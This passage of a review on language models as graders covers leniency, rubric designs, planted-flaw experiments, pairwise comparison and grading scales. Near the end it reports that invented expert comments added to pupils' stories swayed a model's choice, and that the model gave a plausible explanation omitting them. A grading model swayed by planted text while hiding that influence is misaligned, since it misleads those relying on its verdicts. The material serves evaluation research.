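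The proof results give good reasons not to extend this claim to partial credit for long arguments. In the USAMO study, all three graders had the same marking scheme and solution, but o3-mini's average gap was almost three times o4-mini's. In *RealMath-Eval*, DeepSeek-V3.2 made large errors almost twice as often as Qwen 3.5 Plus with the same materials. Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size, but both show that graders can differ substantially even when they use the same rubric.

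The Open Proof Corpus tests the effect of model size more directly. Without a reference solution, R1-Qwen3-8B was 18.6 points less accurate than GPT-5, and with one it was 13.6 points less accurate. Training the small model on expert labels helped more than giving it a reference solution, raising its accuracy by 13 points without one. That gain may be inflated because the test proofs came from the same collection as the training data, but there was also a smaller gain on other data.

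None of these studies tested Lin's graders, which are newer than any of the models in the proof studies and may be much better at following a marking scheme. Lin's "small" graders are also small only compared with other models from the same companies. The claim is plausible for short exam answers with an official key. To test it on proofs, a researcher could have Lin's smaller and larger models grade the MathArena solutions with the same rubrics and compare their average gaps from the human marks.

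### Simple and elaborate rubrics

Rubric graders also mark many kinds of work outside mathematics, where more elaborate ways of using a rubric don't reliably help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five methods on four expert-graded collections: persuasive essays, long written answers about biology, biology tasks carried out by AI agents, and attempts to get AI systems to comply with harmful requests.

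The simplest method put a single rubric in the prompt. It reduced the mean absolute error by 9 to 25 percentage points on a common scale, compared with the report's baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Having a model rewrite the rubric, or using software to optimise the prompt, often added noise or overfitted the artificial examples used for tuning. Presenting the rubric as a list of items may help small models or tasks with many separate requirements, but it had no consistent advantage.

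This seems to conflict with *RefGrader*, where the elaborate workflow was clearly better. That workflow probably helped because it gave the grader the number of points each idea in a particular proof was worth, whereas splitting or rewording an existing rubric adds no such information.

The best single-rubric grader came as close to the expert grades as a small group of non-experts did, and sometimes closer, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Matching non-experts is an easier standard than matching experts, and Dev and colleagues recommend checking any such grader against experts in the field before using it.

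A 9-point reduction in mean absolute error could come from less leniency, less severity or less random error. A rubric can raise or lower marks, as it did in the essay tests by Kucia and colleagues.

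## Planting flaws and measuring the loss of marks

Student essays and research papers don't come with a complete list of their errors, so it's hard to tell why a grader overrated one. A researcher who plants an error knows what the grader should find. The researcher then compares the marks the grader gives to the same work with and without the error.

### The experiment and the penalty ratio

The researcher takes a piece of work that experts have already graded and changes one thing, such as reversing a conclusion or removing a step from a proof. Other experts, who don't know what changed, then grade the flawed version with the same rubric. If they find the flaw, it is detectable, and the difference between the expert grades for the two versions is the number of marks a grader should deduct for it. At least two experts should grade each version, so that one harsh marker doesn't determine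 the deduction.

The model grades both versions several times in separate conversations. It also grades a control version with a harmless edit in the same place, such as a reworded sentence with the same meaning. If the harmless edit lowers the mark as much as the flaw does, the model is responding to the new wording rather than to the error.

A control of this kind prevented a false finding of mild prejudice in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). The study asked eight models to choose the better of two answers, then added a note that the writer of one answer belonged to a group such as refugees or women. For the typical model, these notes changed 3 more verdicts in 100 than asking again did, while a control note describing the writer as a software engineer changed 4.

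The result of a planted-flaw experiment is

penalty ratio = marks deducted / marks due

where the marks deducted are the model's average mark for the control version minus its average mark for the flawed one. Suppose a complete proof earns 7 out of 7 and experts take off 3 marks for a planted flaw. If the model's mark falls from 7 to 6, it has deducted 1 mark of the 3 due, and the penalty ratio is one third.

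The ratio can't show whether the model noticed the flaw, so the researcher also has to read its comments:

| Model's comments | Mark for the flawed proof | Outcome | Penalty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't mention the flaw | 7 | Missed | 0 |
| Name the flaw | 7 | Noticed but not charged for | 0 |
| Name the flaw | 6 | Charged for in part | 1/3 |
| Name the flaw | 4 | Charged for in full | 1 |

If the mark falls but the comments don't mention the flaw, the model may have deducted marks for something else, so the drop isn't good evidence that it found the flaw.

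A single ratio is also noisy. If a model's marks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it grades each version five times, the margin of error on the drop is 1.96 × 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.6 marks. If the measured drop is 1 mark, the true drop could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 marks, and the ratio from 0.13 to 0.54. With many flaws, it is better to divide the total marks deducted by the total marks due than to average the ratios, because random errors have a large effect on the ratio for a flaw worth only 1 mark.

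### What a small drop in score proves

If the drop is reliably smaller than the marks due, the model has undercharged for that flaw in that work. This doesn't prove that the model is lenient overall, because

gap on flawed version = gap on clean version + marks due × (1 − penalty ratio)

The model in the example gave the clean proof the right mark, so its gap on the flawed proof is 0 + 3 × 2/3, or +2. A harsher model might give the clean proof 5 and the flawed one 4. Its penalty ratio is also one third, but it marks the clean proof 2 marks too low and the flawed one correctly.

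In the linear model of the gap, the average penalty ratio is the slope b, since a flaw that lowers the expert grade by 3 should lower the language model's score by 3b. A low ratio is therefore evidence of compression. Measuring the slope this way has an advantage over comparing different essays or papers, because any general tendency to score a particular work highly affects both versions equally and cancels out.

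The cap at the top of the scale can produce a low ratio without any compression. Suppose a grader adds 2 marks to everything but can't go above 7. It gives the clean proof 7 and the flawed one 6, the same marks as the model in the example. To distinguish this grader from one that deducts too little for flaws, the researcher can plant a flaw worth the same number of marks in a work that experts gave 5. The grader that adds 2 marks will now lower its mark from 7 to 4, while the one that deducts too little will still take off only 1 mark.

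### Contradictions in conference papers

The largest of the recent tests on research papers measured how often models found planted errors, but not how many marks they deducted for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models that can read figures as well as text. Both finished training before the papers existed, so neither could have seen the real reviews.

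The errors were of three kinds:

- **Numeric contradictions.** An abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up, for example, while the results still gave 2.25.
- **Logical contradictions.** A paper that had trained and tested its model on separate data now claimed to have used the same data for both, although other passages still described the separation.
- **Contradictions between text and figures.** The text described a steadily falling curve as rising after a certain point. For nine errors, the only contrary evidence was in the figure itself.

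Alharbi ran 18 experiments. Six used clean papers, with or without figures and with the authors' names either hidden, linked to prestigious universities, or linked to invented obscure ones. The other twelve used the flawed papers in the same six combinations, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to check numbers and figures against the text. Each model reviewed each paper three times in every experiment, which produced 9,900 reviews.

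| Errors found | Ordinary prompt, text only | Ordinary prompt, with figures | Checking prompt, text only | Checking prompt, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11% | 6% | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | 18% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

Overall, the models found 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary prompt and 22.2% with the checking prompt. Pixtral found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant with a p-value of 0.08. Qwen found less than 30% of those and almost none of the numeric contradictions. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

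The checking prompt may have made the models better at finding flaws, or it may only have made them report more flaws, real or not. Alharbi used it only on flawed papers, so we can't tell from the study how many false reports it would have produced on clean ones.

Adding the figures raised Qwen's average scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10 and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. Under the ordinary prompt, both models also found fewer errors when they had the figures. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received.

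The study doesn't report how far scores fell when a paper contained errors, so it gives no penalty ratio. The scores of the clean papers suggest the drop was small. Without figures, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances, while the human averages were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. A model that barely distinguishes a clear rejection from a clear acceptance seems unlikely to deduct much for one wrong number.

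Comparing the scores for the clean and flawed versions of the 55 papers would show how far the scores actually dropped. The affiliation changes would be a useful benchmark because they were harmless and moved each model's average score by no more than 0.05 points. Even then, each flawed paper contained two or three errors on average, and nobody established how many points a grader should deduct for any of them.

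### A hundred errors in psychology papers

More recent models did much better on a different set of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors included faulty statistics, unsupported causal claims and doubtful measures.

Litvak's first set was too easy, because the models found the inserted mistakes almost immediately. To make the test harder, he began deleting information as well as altering it. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis needed, and in another he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. An inserted mistake usually contradicts something else in the paper, so a reader can find it by comparing passages. After a deletion, everything left may be true, so the reader has to know what should have been there. Litvak points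 to an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they were given the original document.

A language model compared each system's comments with the planted errors and counted the matches. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services, and the rest are general-purpose models.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments made | Comments per error found |
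|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
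| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

With only 100 errors, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the systems in the middle of the table means little.

Together, the systems found 93 of the errors, 22 more than GPT-5.5, the best one, found alone. Their misses were not fully independent, since three systems with independent misses and catch rates of 71%, 66% and 60% would be expected to find 96. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, so the benefit came from combining different models.

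All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statements about pre-registration and about reporting every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The systems that found the most errors also tended to make the most comments, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. Some may have identified real problems in the original papers. The eleven systems in the table made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, so an author who pooled them would have a lot to read even after removing duplicates. An inexpensive partial check would be to run each system on the unaltered papers and count how many comments the matching model still credits with finding a planted error, since all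 of those matches would be false.

The study also doesn't measure the loss of marks. It records whether a system detects each error, but a system could detect all 100 and still recommend every paper for publication.

### Proofs with errors matched to a marking scheme

Olympiad proofs are better suited to measuring the loss of marks, because the marking scheme assigns marks to each step. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the Trojan-Bench benchmark from the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They started with correct reference solutions, picked a target mark from 0 to 7 for each new version, and inserted errors that should reduce the score to that target. They produced 48 solutions this way, with errors such as logical gaps, misapplied theorems and calculation slips.

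Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one mark of each other on 85%. Their QWK was 0.76 and their correlation was 0.89. Because the experts' average marks were almost equal, such a large difference between QWK and correlation implies that one expert's marks were only a little over half as spread out as the other's, unless the paper averaged the statistics over the six problems. The marks the solutions deserve are therefore less certain than the high correlation suggests.

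Twenty graders then marked the solutions using the marking scheme and reference solution, and fourteen of them also marked the solutions without either. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before giving a mark.

| Grader | Average gap, with materials | QWK, with materials | Average gap, without | QWK, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | 0.06 | +0.80 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.91 | 0.08 | +1.04 | 0.18 |
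| Prometheus 8×7B | +2.46 | 0.03 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.07 | 0.29 | −2.83 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +2.06 | 0.23 | −2.51 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.01 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.94 | 0.28 | −1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.90 | 0.29 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus 7B | +1.90 | 0.01 | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.46 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.37 | 0.47 | +1.57 | 0.37 |
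| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.35 | 0.45 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first setting) | +1.25 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | +1.18 | 0.51 | −0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (second setting) | +1.10 | 0.52 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | +0.96 | 0.56 | −0.60 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | +0.26 | 0.61 | −0.87 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.02 | 0.59 | – | – |
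| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | −0.62 | 0.63 | −1.41 | 0.40 |

With the materials, 18 of the 20 graders were lenient on average, and none agreed with the expert marks as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. The average gap between each grader's marks and the experts' has a margin of error of at least half a mark, so the smallest gaps could be zero. Thinking almost eliminated DeepSeek-V3.2's leniency and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly severe, but it barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6.

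The materials made 13 of the 14 graders more lenient, and the average gap rose from −0.5 to +1.5 marks. In *RefGrader*, by contrast, a reference solution and rubric together halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's leniency. The way Ospanov and colleagues made the flawed proofs may explain the difference. Each one is an altered copy of the reference solution, so a grader that compares the two will find that they match almost everywhere and may overlook the flaw. The AI-written proofs in *RefGrader* were not copies, so they did not create this problem. Giving the graders a correct solution that takes a different approach would test this explanation.

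Ospanov and colleagues suggest another explanation for the smaller models, that a list of available points encourages them to award most of the points on each line. Both explanations could be true, and giving graders the marking scheme and the reference solution separately would show how much each contributes.

The severe marks given without the materials aren't necessarily more accurate. The materials raised the average QWK from 0.32 to 0.39, although QWK fell for four graders. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking graded nearly 3 marks too low without the materials and 2 marks too high with them, and its agreement with the experts was poor both times.

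These figures also give a rough penalty ratio. According to the paper, a grader that always gave full marks would be wrong by about 3 marks on average, so the experts must have deducted about 3 marks per solution. If a grader would give the unaltered proofs 7, then

average penalty ratio ≈ 1 − average gap / 3

With the materials, the ratio of marks deducted to marks due is about 0.7 for GPT-5, a little over 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and close to zero for GPT-4o. It is about 1.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking, which means that model deducted more than was due. The assumption about unaltered proofs is reasonable when the grader has the reference solution, but risky when it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.2's low marks without materials could mean that it deducted heavily for the errors or that it would also have given the correct proofs low marks. Grading the six reference solutions in the same way would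 show which.

Most of the flawed proofs contained more than one error, so the ratios describe the total deduction for each proof. They can't show whether a grader missed one error completely or deducted too few marks for each one.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested MABGrader, a method in which the model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, rating the promising ones more often. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary runs, this reduced Kimi K2.5's average gap from +2.15 to +0.20 and Gemini 3 Pro's from +1.38 to +0.34. Gemini's QWK rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Qwen3.5-27B became too harsh, with its gap moving from +1.81 to −0.98, though its QWK also improved. These results suggest that some of the leniency arises because ordinary runs don't properly evaluate lower marks, and that a model can rate a lower mark as fair after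 writing a justification for it.

### Broken reasoning behind a correct answer

A grader that checks only the final answer will miss errors in the reasoning. CALM, a 2025 benchmark of biases in model graders, tests for this by showing a model two answers that reach the same correct result. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the better answer so that its reasoning is nonsense but its conclusion stays the same. A model that chose that answer before the rewrite should now choose the other one.

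Lukassen and colleagues ran the test on 500 mathematics and science questions. The table shows how often each model changed its verdict, and how often it had initially preferred the better answer, measured on a slightly larger set of the same questions.

| Model | Changed its verdict | Preferred the better answer before the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99% |
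| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 98% |

The eight other models in the study, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, changed their verdicts 88% to 99% of the time.

The first column overstates how often some models missed flaws. If a model already preferred the second answer, it was right to keep that verdict after the rewrite, but the test counts the unchanged verdict as a missed flaw. GPT-6.1 Sol had preferred the second answer about 6% of the time, which accounts for most of its 8% of unchanged verdicts. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly missed a lot of broken reasoning.

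We can learn little about subtle errors from these high rates, because the test is easy. In one rewritten answer, the price of a magazine depends on unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx. Litvak's first set of errors turned out to be just as easy. A harder version of the test would break a single step and leave the rest of the argument sound.

The test also doesn't measure how many marks a flaw loses. Both original answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so even a small penalty for nonsense would reverse the preference. A model could pass every item and still give the broken answer 6 out of 7.

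### How well planted errors represent real ones

A grader's catch rate depends on the mix of errors. A grader that finds 80% of inserted mistakes and 40% of omissions will find 60% of the errors on a test with equal numbers of each. It would find only 48% of the errors in real papers if four-fifths of them were omissions. Litvak spread his errors evenly over many categories because nobody knows how common each category is in published psychology.

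He considers estimating the real mix of errors from the systems' own output. If a system catches 10% of planted errors of a certain kind and finds 5 errors of that kind in a sample of real papers, the true number is probably about 50. This method fails for any kind of error that no system catches, because the number found is always zero. It would also count false alarms as real errors. Having experts search a random sample of papers for errors would be slower but much more reliable.

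Language models often write the planted errors, which could give some graders an advantage. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the flawed papers and decided which errors each reviewer had found. It found more errors than Qwen, the other reviewer, under every condition. Pixtral may be the better reviewer, but it may also be good at spotting the kinds of errors it would think of itself. Biased counting is less of a concern, because Alharbi checked 63 of the decisions by hand and agreed with 92% of them, with similar agreement for both reviewers.

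Ospanov and colleagues tested model-written errors more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 200 flawed solutions to problems from four competitions and did not use it as a grader. On the 48 solutions to 2025 USAMO problems, the graders' QWK was 0.07 higher than on the solutions with human-made errors, so the model-written errors were slightly easier to grade. A grader from the same company as the error-writer may have benefited more than most. Among the ten graders tested on both collections with the materials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking ranked fourth on the human-made errors and second on the full set of model-written ones. But agreement improved even more for Qwen3.5-9B, which has no connection with Claude. Repeating the test with errors written by models from several companies would show whether graders do better on errors written by a model from their own company.

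People miss errors too, so a grader that misses some isn't necessarily worse than an expert. Even with a detailed marking scheme, the two experts on Trojan-Bench differed by more than one mark on 15% of the proofs. Neither Alharbi nor Litvak gave the flawed papers to human reviewers, so a catch rate of 12% or 71% can't be compared with that of a journal's usual reviewers. Litvak didn't check all 100 of the errors he planted by hand, so some may be harder to detect than he intended, or may not be errors at all. Asking psychologists to review the same ten papers, without telling them about the planted errors, would address both problems.

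## Absolute scores, pairwise comparisons and the choice of scale

A grader can compare two works and choose the better one instead of marking each on a scale. Many leaderboards rank AI systems this way. Pairwise comparison produces no marks that could be inflated, so it cannot reveal whether a grader is generally lenient. Other biases still affect the choices.

### Why a comparison has no level

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, gives each work a single number for its quality. The probability that a grader prefers Work 1 to Work 2 is

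e^d / (1 + e^d), where d = quality of Work 1 − quality of Work 2

If the qualities are 1.5 and 0.5, d is 1 and the grader prefers Work 1 with probability 73%. A grader that overrates both works by 2 puts them at 3.5 and 2.5, so d and the probability stay the same. No number of comparisons would distinguish this grader from an accurate one. Grader A in the four-work example adds 1.5 marks to every work, so it would make the same choice as the experts in every pair.

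Leniency towards only some answers affects pairwise choices. If a grader adds a mark to long answers but not to short ones, long answers will win too often. Pairwise comparisons can therefore reveal a grader's preference for long answers or for its own output.

A researcher can restore an absolute level by including anchors, works that experts have already graded. Suppose comparisons among the anchors put a work that experts graded 6 at a quality of 0 and one that they graded 8 at a quality of 2, so one unit of quality equals one mark. A new essay beats the first anchor in 62% of comparisons and the second in 18%. The log-odds of these rates are about 0.5 and −1.5, which put the essay half a unit above the first anchor and a unit and a half below the second. Both results imply a grade of 6.5. If the same model gives the essay an 8 when it grades the essay without comparing it to others, the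 signed gap is about +1.5.

The overall level of the grades comes entirely from the experts, so anchors graded by a harsh panel make every new work's grade too low. The anchors also have to resemble the new works. If a grader prefers polished AI prose to students' writing, it will place AI-written essays too high against anchors written by students.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so a grader that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports violations in 10.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. No single set of quality scores can reproduce such choices, though the estimates may still be useful with enough comparisons.

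### Using both formats to diagnose compression

If a grader gives a strong essay and a weaker one the same mark, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may be able to but not use the scale to show the difference. Asking it to choose the better essay distinguishes between these explanations. The researcher should present each pair in both orders, because some models favour the first essay shown and others the second.

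| Marks | Choice between the two works | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Usually the one experts prefer | The grader can tell them apart but compresses its marks |
| Same | Each about half the time | The grader can't tell them apart |
| Same | Usually the one experts think is worse | Something other than quality decides the choice |

The test needs expert grades, since a grader could choose consistently for a bad reason such as length. It also needs a fair number of tied pairs, because even with 100 pairs, a grader that guessed would usually be right between 40 and 60 times.

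Results from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, suggest that GPT-4o could tell apart many answers that it gave the same mark. They tested GPT-4o on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with the better one labelled. It gave both answers the same mark out of 9 in 17% of the pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its marks identified the better answer 84.0% of the time, so they were right on about 91% of the pairs with different marks.

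When GPT-4o chose between the answers directly, it was right on 90.5% of all pairs. If its choices were only as accurate as its marks on the untied pairs, they were right on about 88% of the tied ones. Even if they were right on 95% of the untied pairs, they were right on about 69% of the tied ones, which is well above chance.

### Confident prose and close comparisons

Pairwise comparison can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi and colleagues had four open-weight models, two Llama and two Qwen, judge pairs of MT-Bench answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any errors. The models now preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied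 by the scores flipped in 9% of cases. Across models and styles, flip rates ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% for pairwise comparisons and from 7% to 12% for scores.

Some of the flips may not have been mistakes. The study measured changes from each model's own first verdict, which may have been wrong, and it had no harmless rewrite as a control, so some close pairs might have flipped after any rewording.

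A second experiment used answers of known quality, which makes it easier to interpret. GPT-4 wrote answers to questions that came with three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and software checked whether each answer followed them. When two answers both followed all the instructions, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while the models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. (The paper describes its scores as weighted averages, which would almost never tie exactly, so it presumably rounded them first.)

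A grader that gives every answer the same mark will also have a high tie rate, so a high tie rate doesn't prove that the scores were accurate. But when one answer broke an instruction and sounded more assertive, the scores identified the better answer about as often as before, while the pairwise choices became much less accurate.

Absolute scores can also produce a stable ranking that is wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models, then made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise choices and moved less in one based on scores. However, the scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

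### When pairwise choices agree better with people

Wang and colleagues compared the two formats on pairs where the better answer was known. The table shows how often each grader identified that answer. For each format, it gives results from the better of two prompts, only one of which asked for a short explanation first.

| Grader | RewardBench, separate scores | RewardBench, direct choice | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, direct choice |
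|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

GPT-4o did better when choosing directly between two answers than when scoring them separately, while the three small models did worse. Having the small models score both answers in one prompt recovered much of the loss. On MT-Bench, Mistral 7B reached 80.4% accuracy this way, considerably higher than with separate scores.

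GPT-4o's advantage with direct choices is compatible with the flips that Tripathi and colleagues found. Suppose style adds 1 to the apparent quality of the worse answer in the Bradley–Terry model:

| True difference in quality | Chance of choosing the better answer | Chance after the style change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

Style reverses the usual verdict only on the close pair. Wang and colleagues tested mostly clear cases, and from MT-Bench they used only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which people agreed unanimously. Tripathi and colleagues included pairs of equal quality but didn't test GPT-4o. Because whole-number scores round away small differences, they are more robust to style but also miss slight improvements in quality.

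People also like confident writing, as Tripathi and colleagues point out, so some of the agreement between pairwise choices and human preferences could come from a shared bias.

### Comparative judgement of school writing

Some schools already grade writing by comparative judgement, in which teachers see two scripts at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model then combines many teachers' choices into a single scale. No More Marking, an organisation that runs these assessments, reports that the choices are much more reliable than marks given against a mark scheme. A school that wants to set a pass mark or compare year groups still has to include anchors.

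The organisation tested whether a language model could replace the teachers. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons of 48 stories by ten-year-olds, all of which teachers had already judged. Reversing the order of the scripts changed 23% of its decisions, usually in favour of the second script. Teachers chose the left-hand script in 51% of 37 million decisions.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because teachers who guessed on close pairs would choose each side equally often but still change many decisions on a second look. If all of the model's changed decisions favoured the second script, it chose that script about 61.5% of the time over both orders. That figure is more comparable to the teachers' 51%, and it still shows a much stronger position bias in the model.

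The model was also easy to mislead. When the prompt included two invented experts who said the weaker story was better, the model changed 75% of its decisions and agreed with the teachers on only 15%. In another test, on a single pair, the researchers added invented expert comments to the ends of the stories themselves, a trick that a pupil could also try. The model switched to the story with the favourable comments and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention them.

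No More Marking concluded that a model couldn't judge writing without people involved. The model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now two years old. Current models may do better, but the result is a reason to repeat the tests before relying on a newer model.

### The width and numbering of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the width of a grading scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so only the range changed. The table shows the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation between the models' average ratings and those of different groups of students.

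| Scale | All 12 students | Six men | Six women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

The paper recommends the 0–5 scale, but that scale has only a tiny lead over 0–100. The poor result for 0–10 may have more to do with the students than the models. On 0–10, the men's agreement with the models fell much more than the women's, and the men's agreement with each other fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two scales. One or two men who used the 0–10 scale differently could explain most of the drop.

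The best scale also varied between benchmarks. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and on the 0–100 scale for a test of sentence similarity. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so these differences are uncertain too.

A model's marks on one scale don't always match its marks on another, even after rescaling. When the models rated the same items on all three scales, the agreement between their own rescaled marks averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. A difference in leniency between two studies of open-ended work could therefore come partly from their scales.

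Changing only the numbers on a five-point scale can affect how well a model's scores correlate with human scores. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small models rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries on scales of 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. The Spearman correlation between Qwen2.5 14B's scores and human scores was 0.468 on the 1–5 scale and 0.313 on the 2–6 scale. On the 2–6 scale, two Llama models gave mostly 4s, while two smaller Qwen models gave mostly 2s.

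### Ten newer models and 120 designs

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, published in October, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested more recent models. They combined ten reasoning models, three prompts and four scales (1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1 and 0–100) into 120 designs. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The researchers converted every score to the 1–7 scale, then compared the results with the average ratings of 10 or 15 people.

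Most designs were close to the human ratings, with an average absolute gap of 0.11 points. But changing only the scale moved one toxicity grader's average by 0.93 points. Most of the problem came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which models rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models took 0 to mean "neutral". A 0 converts to a 4 on the 1–7 scale, which is 3 points too high for a harmless sentence, so making this mistake on one sentence in ten would produce an average gap of about 0.3 points. Among the other scales, switching from one to another changed the toxicity gap by only 0.07 points on average.

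The mean absolute error was 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 on the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. The last two allowed only whole numbers, so each had just seven possible marks. Average human ratings are fractional, so even a perfect grader that had to round to the nearest whole mark would be off by about 0.25 points on average. The result may not contradict the recommendation of a 0–5 scale, because Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. Together, the studies suggest that a grader needs enough possible marks to express small differences, and that the highest number on the scale matters less.

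Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions matched the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%. They define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are wrong approvals, and a longer, more detailed prompt reduced it from 81.3% to 52.4%. Because errors were rare, this reduction has only a small effect on the pass rate. At 96.5% accuracy, the pass rate would be about 2.2 points too high at the first leniency figure and about 0.2 points too high at the second.

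The true leniency could be greater than measured, because the correct verdict for 553 of the 600 answers was defined as the one that at least 90% of the designs gave. An error that nearly all of them shared would therefore count as correct. In every design, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong approvals. It may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them, and testing it on answers from another company's model would help to show whether it did.

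The choice of model had the largest overall effect, but no model was consistently best. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five models ranked first at least once for sentiment and six for toxicity. The grader a researcher chooses may therefore depend on which combination they test.

### Labels and positions

Relabelling the points on a grading scale affects individual scores more than the overall level. Li, Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed about 24% of its scores when the rubric ran from 5 down to 1. When they replaced the numbers with letters, it changed 18% to 20% of its scores, depending on the benchmark, and with Roman numerals it changed 16% to 23%. The largest change was 52% of scores, for Qwen3-32B with Roman numerals on MT-Bench.

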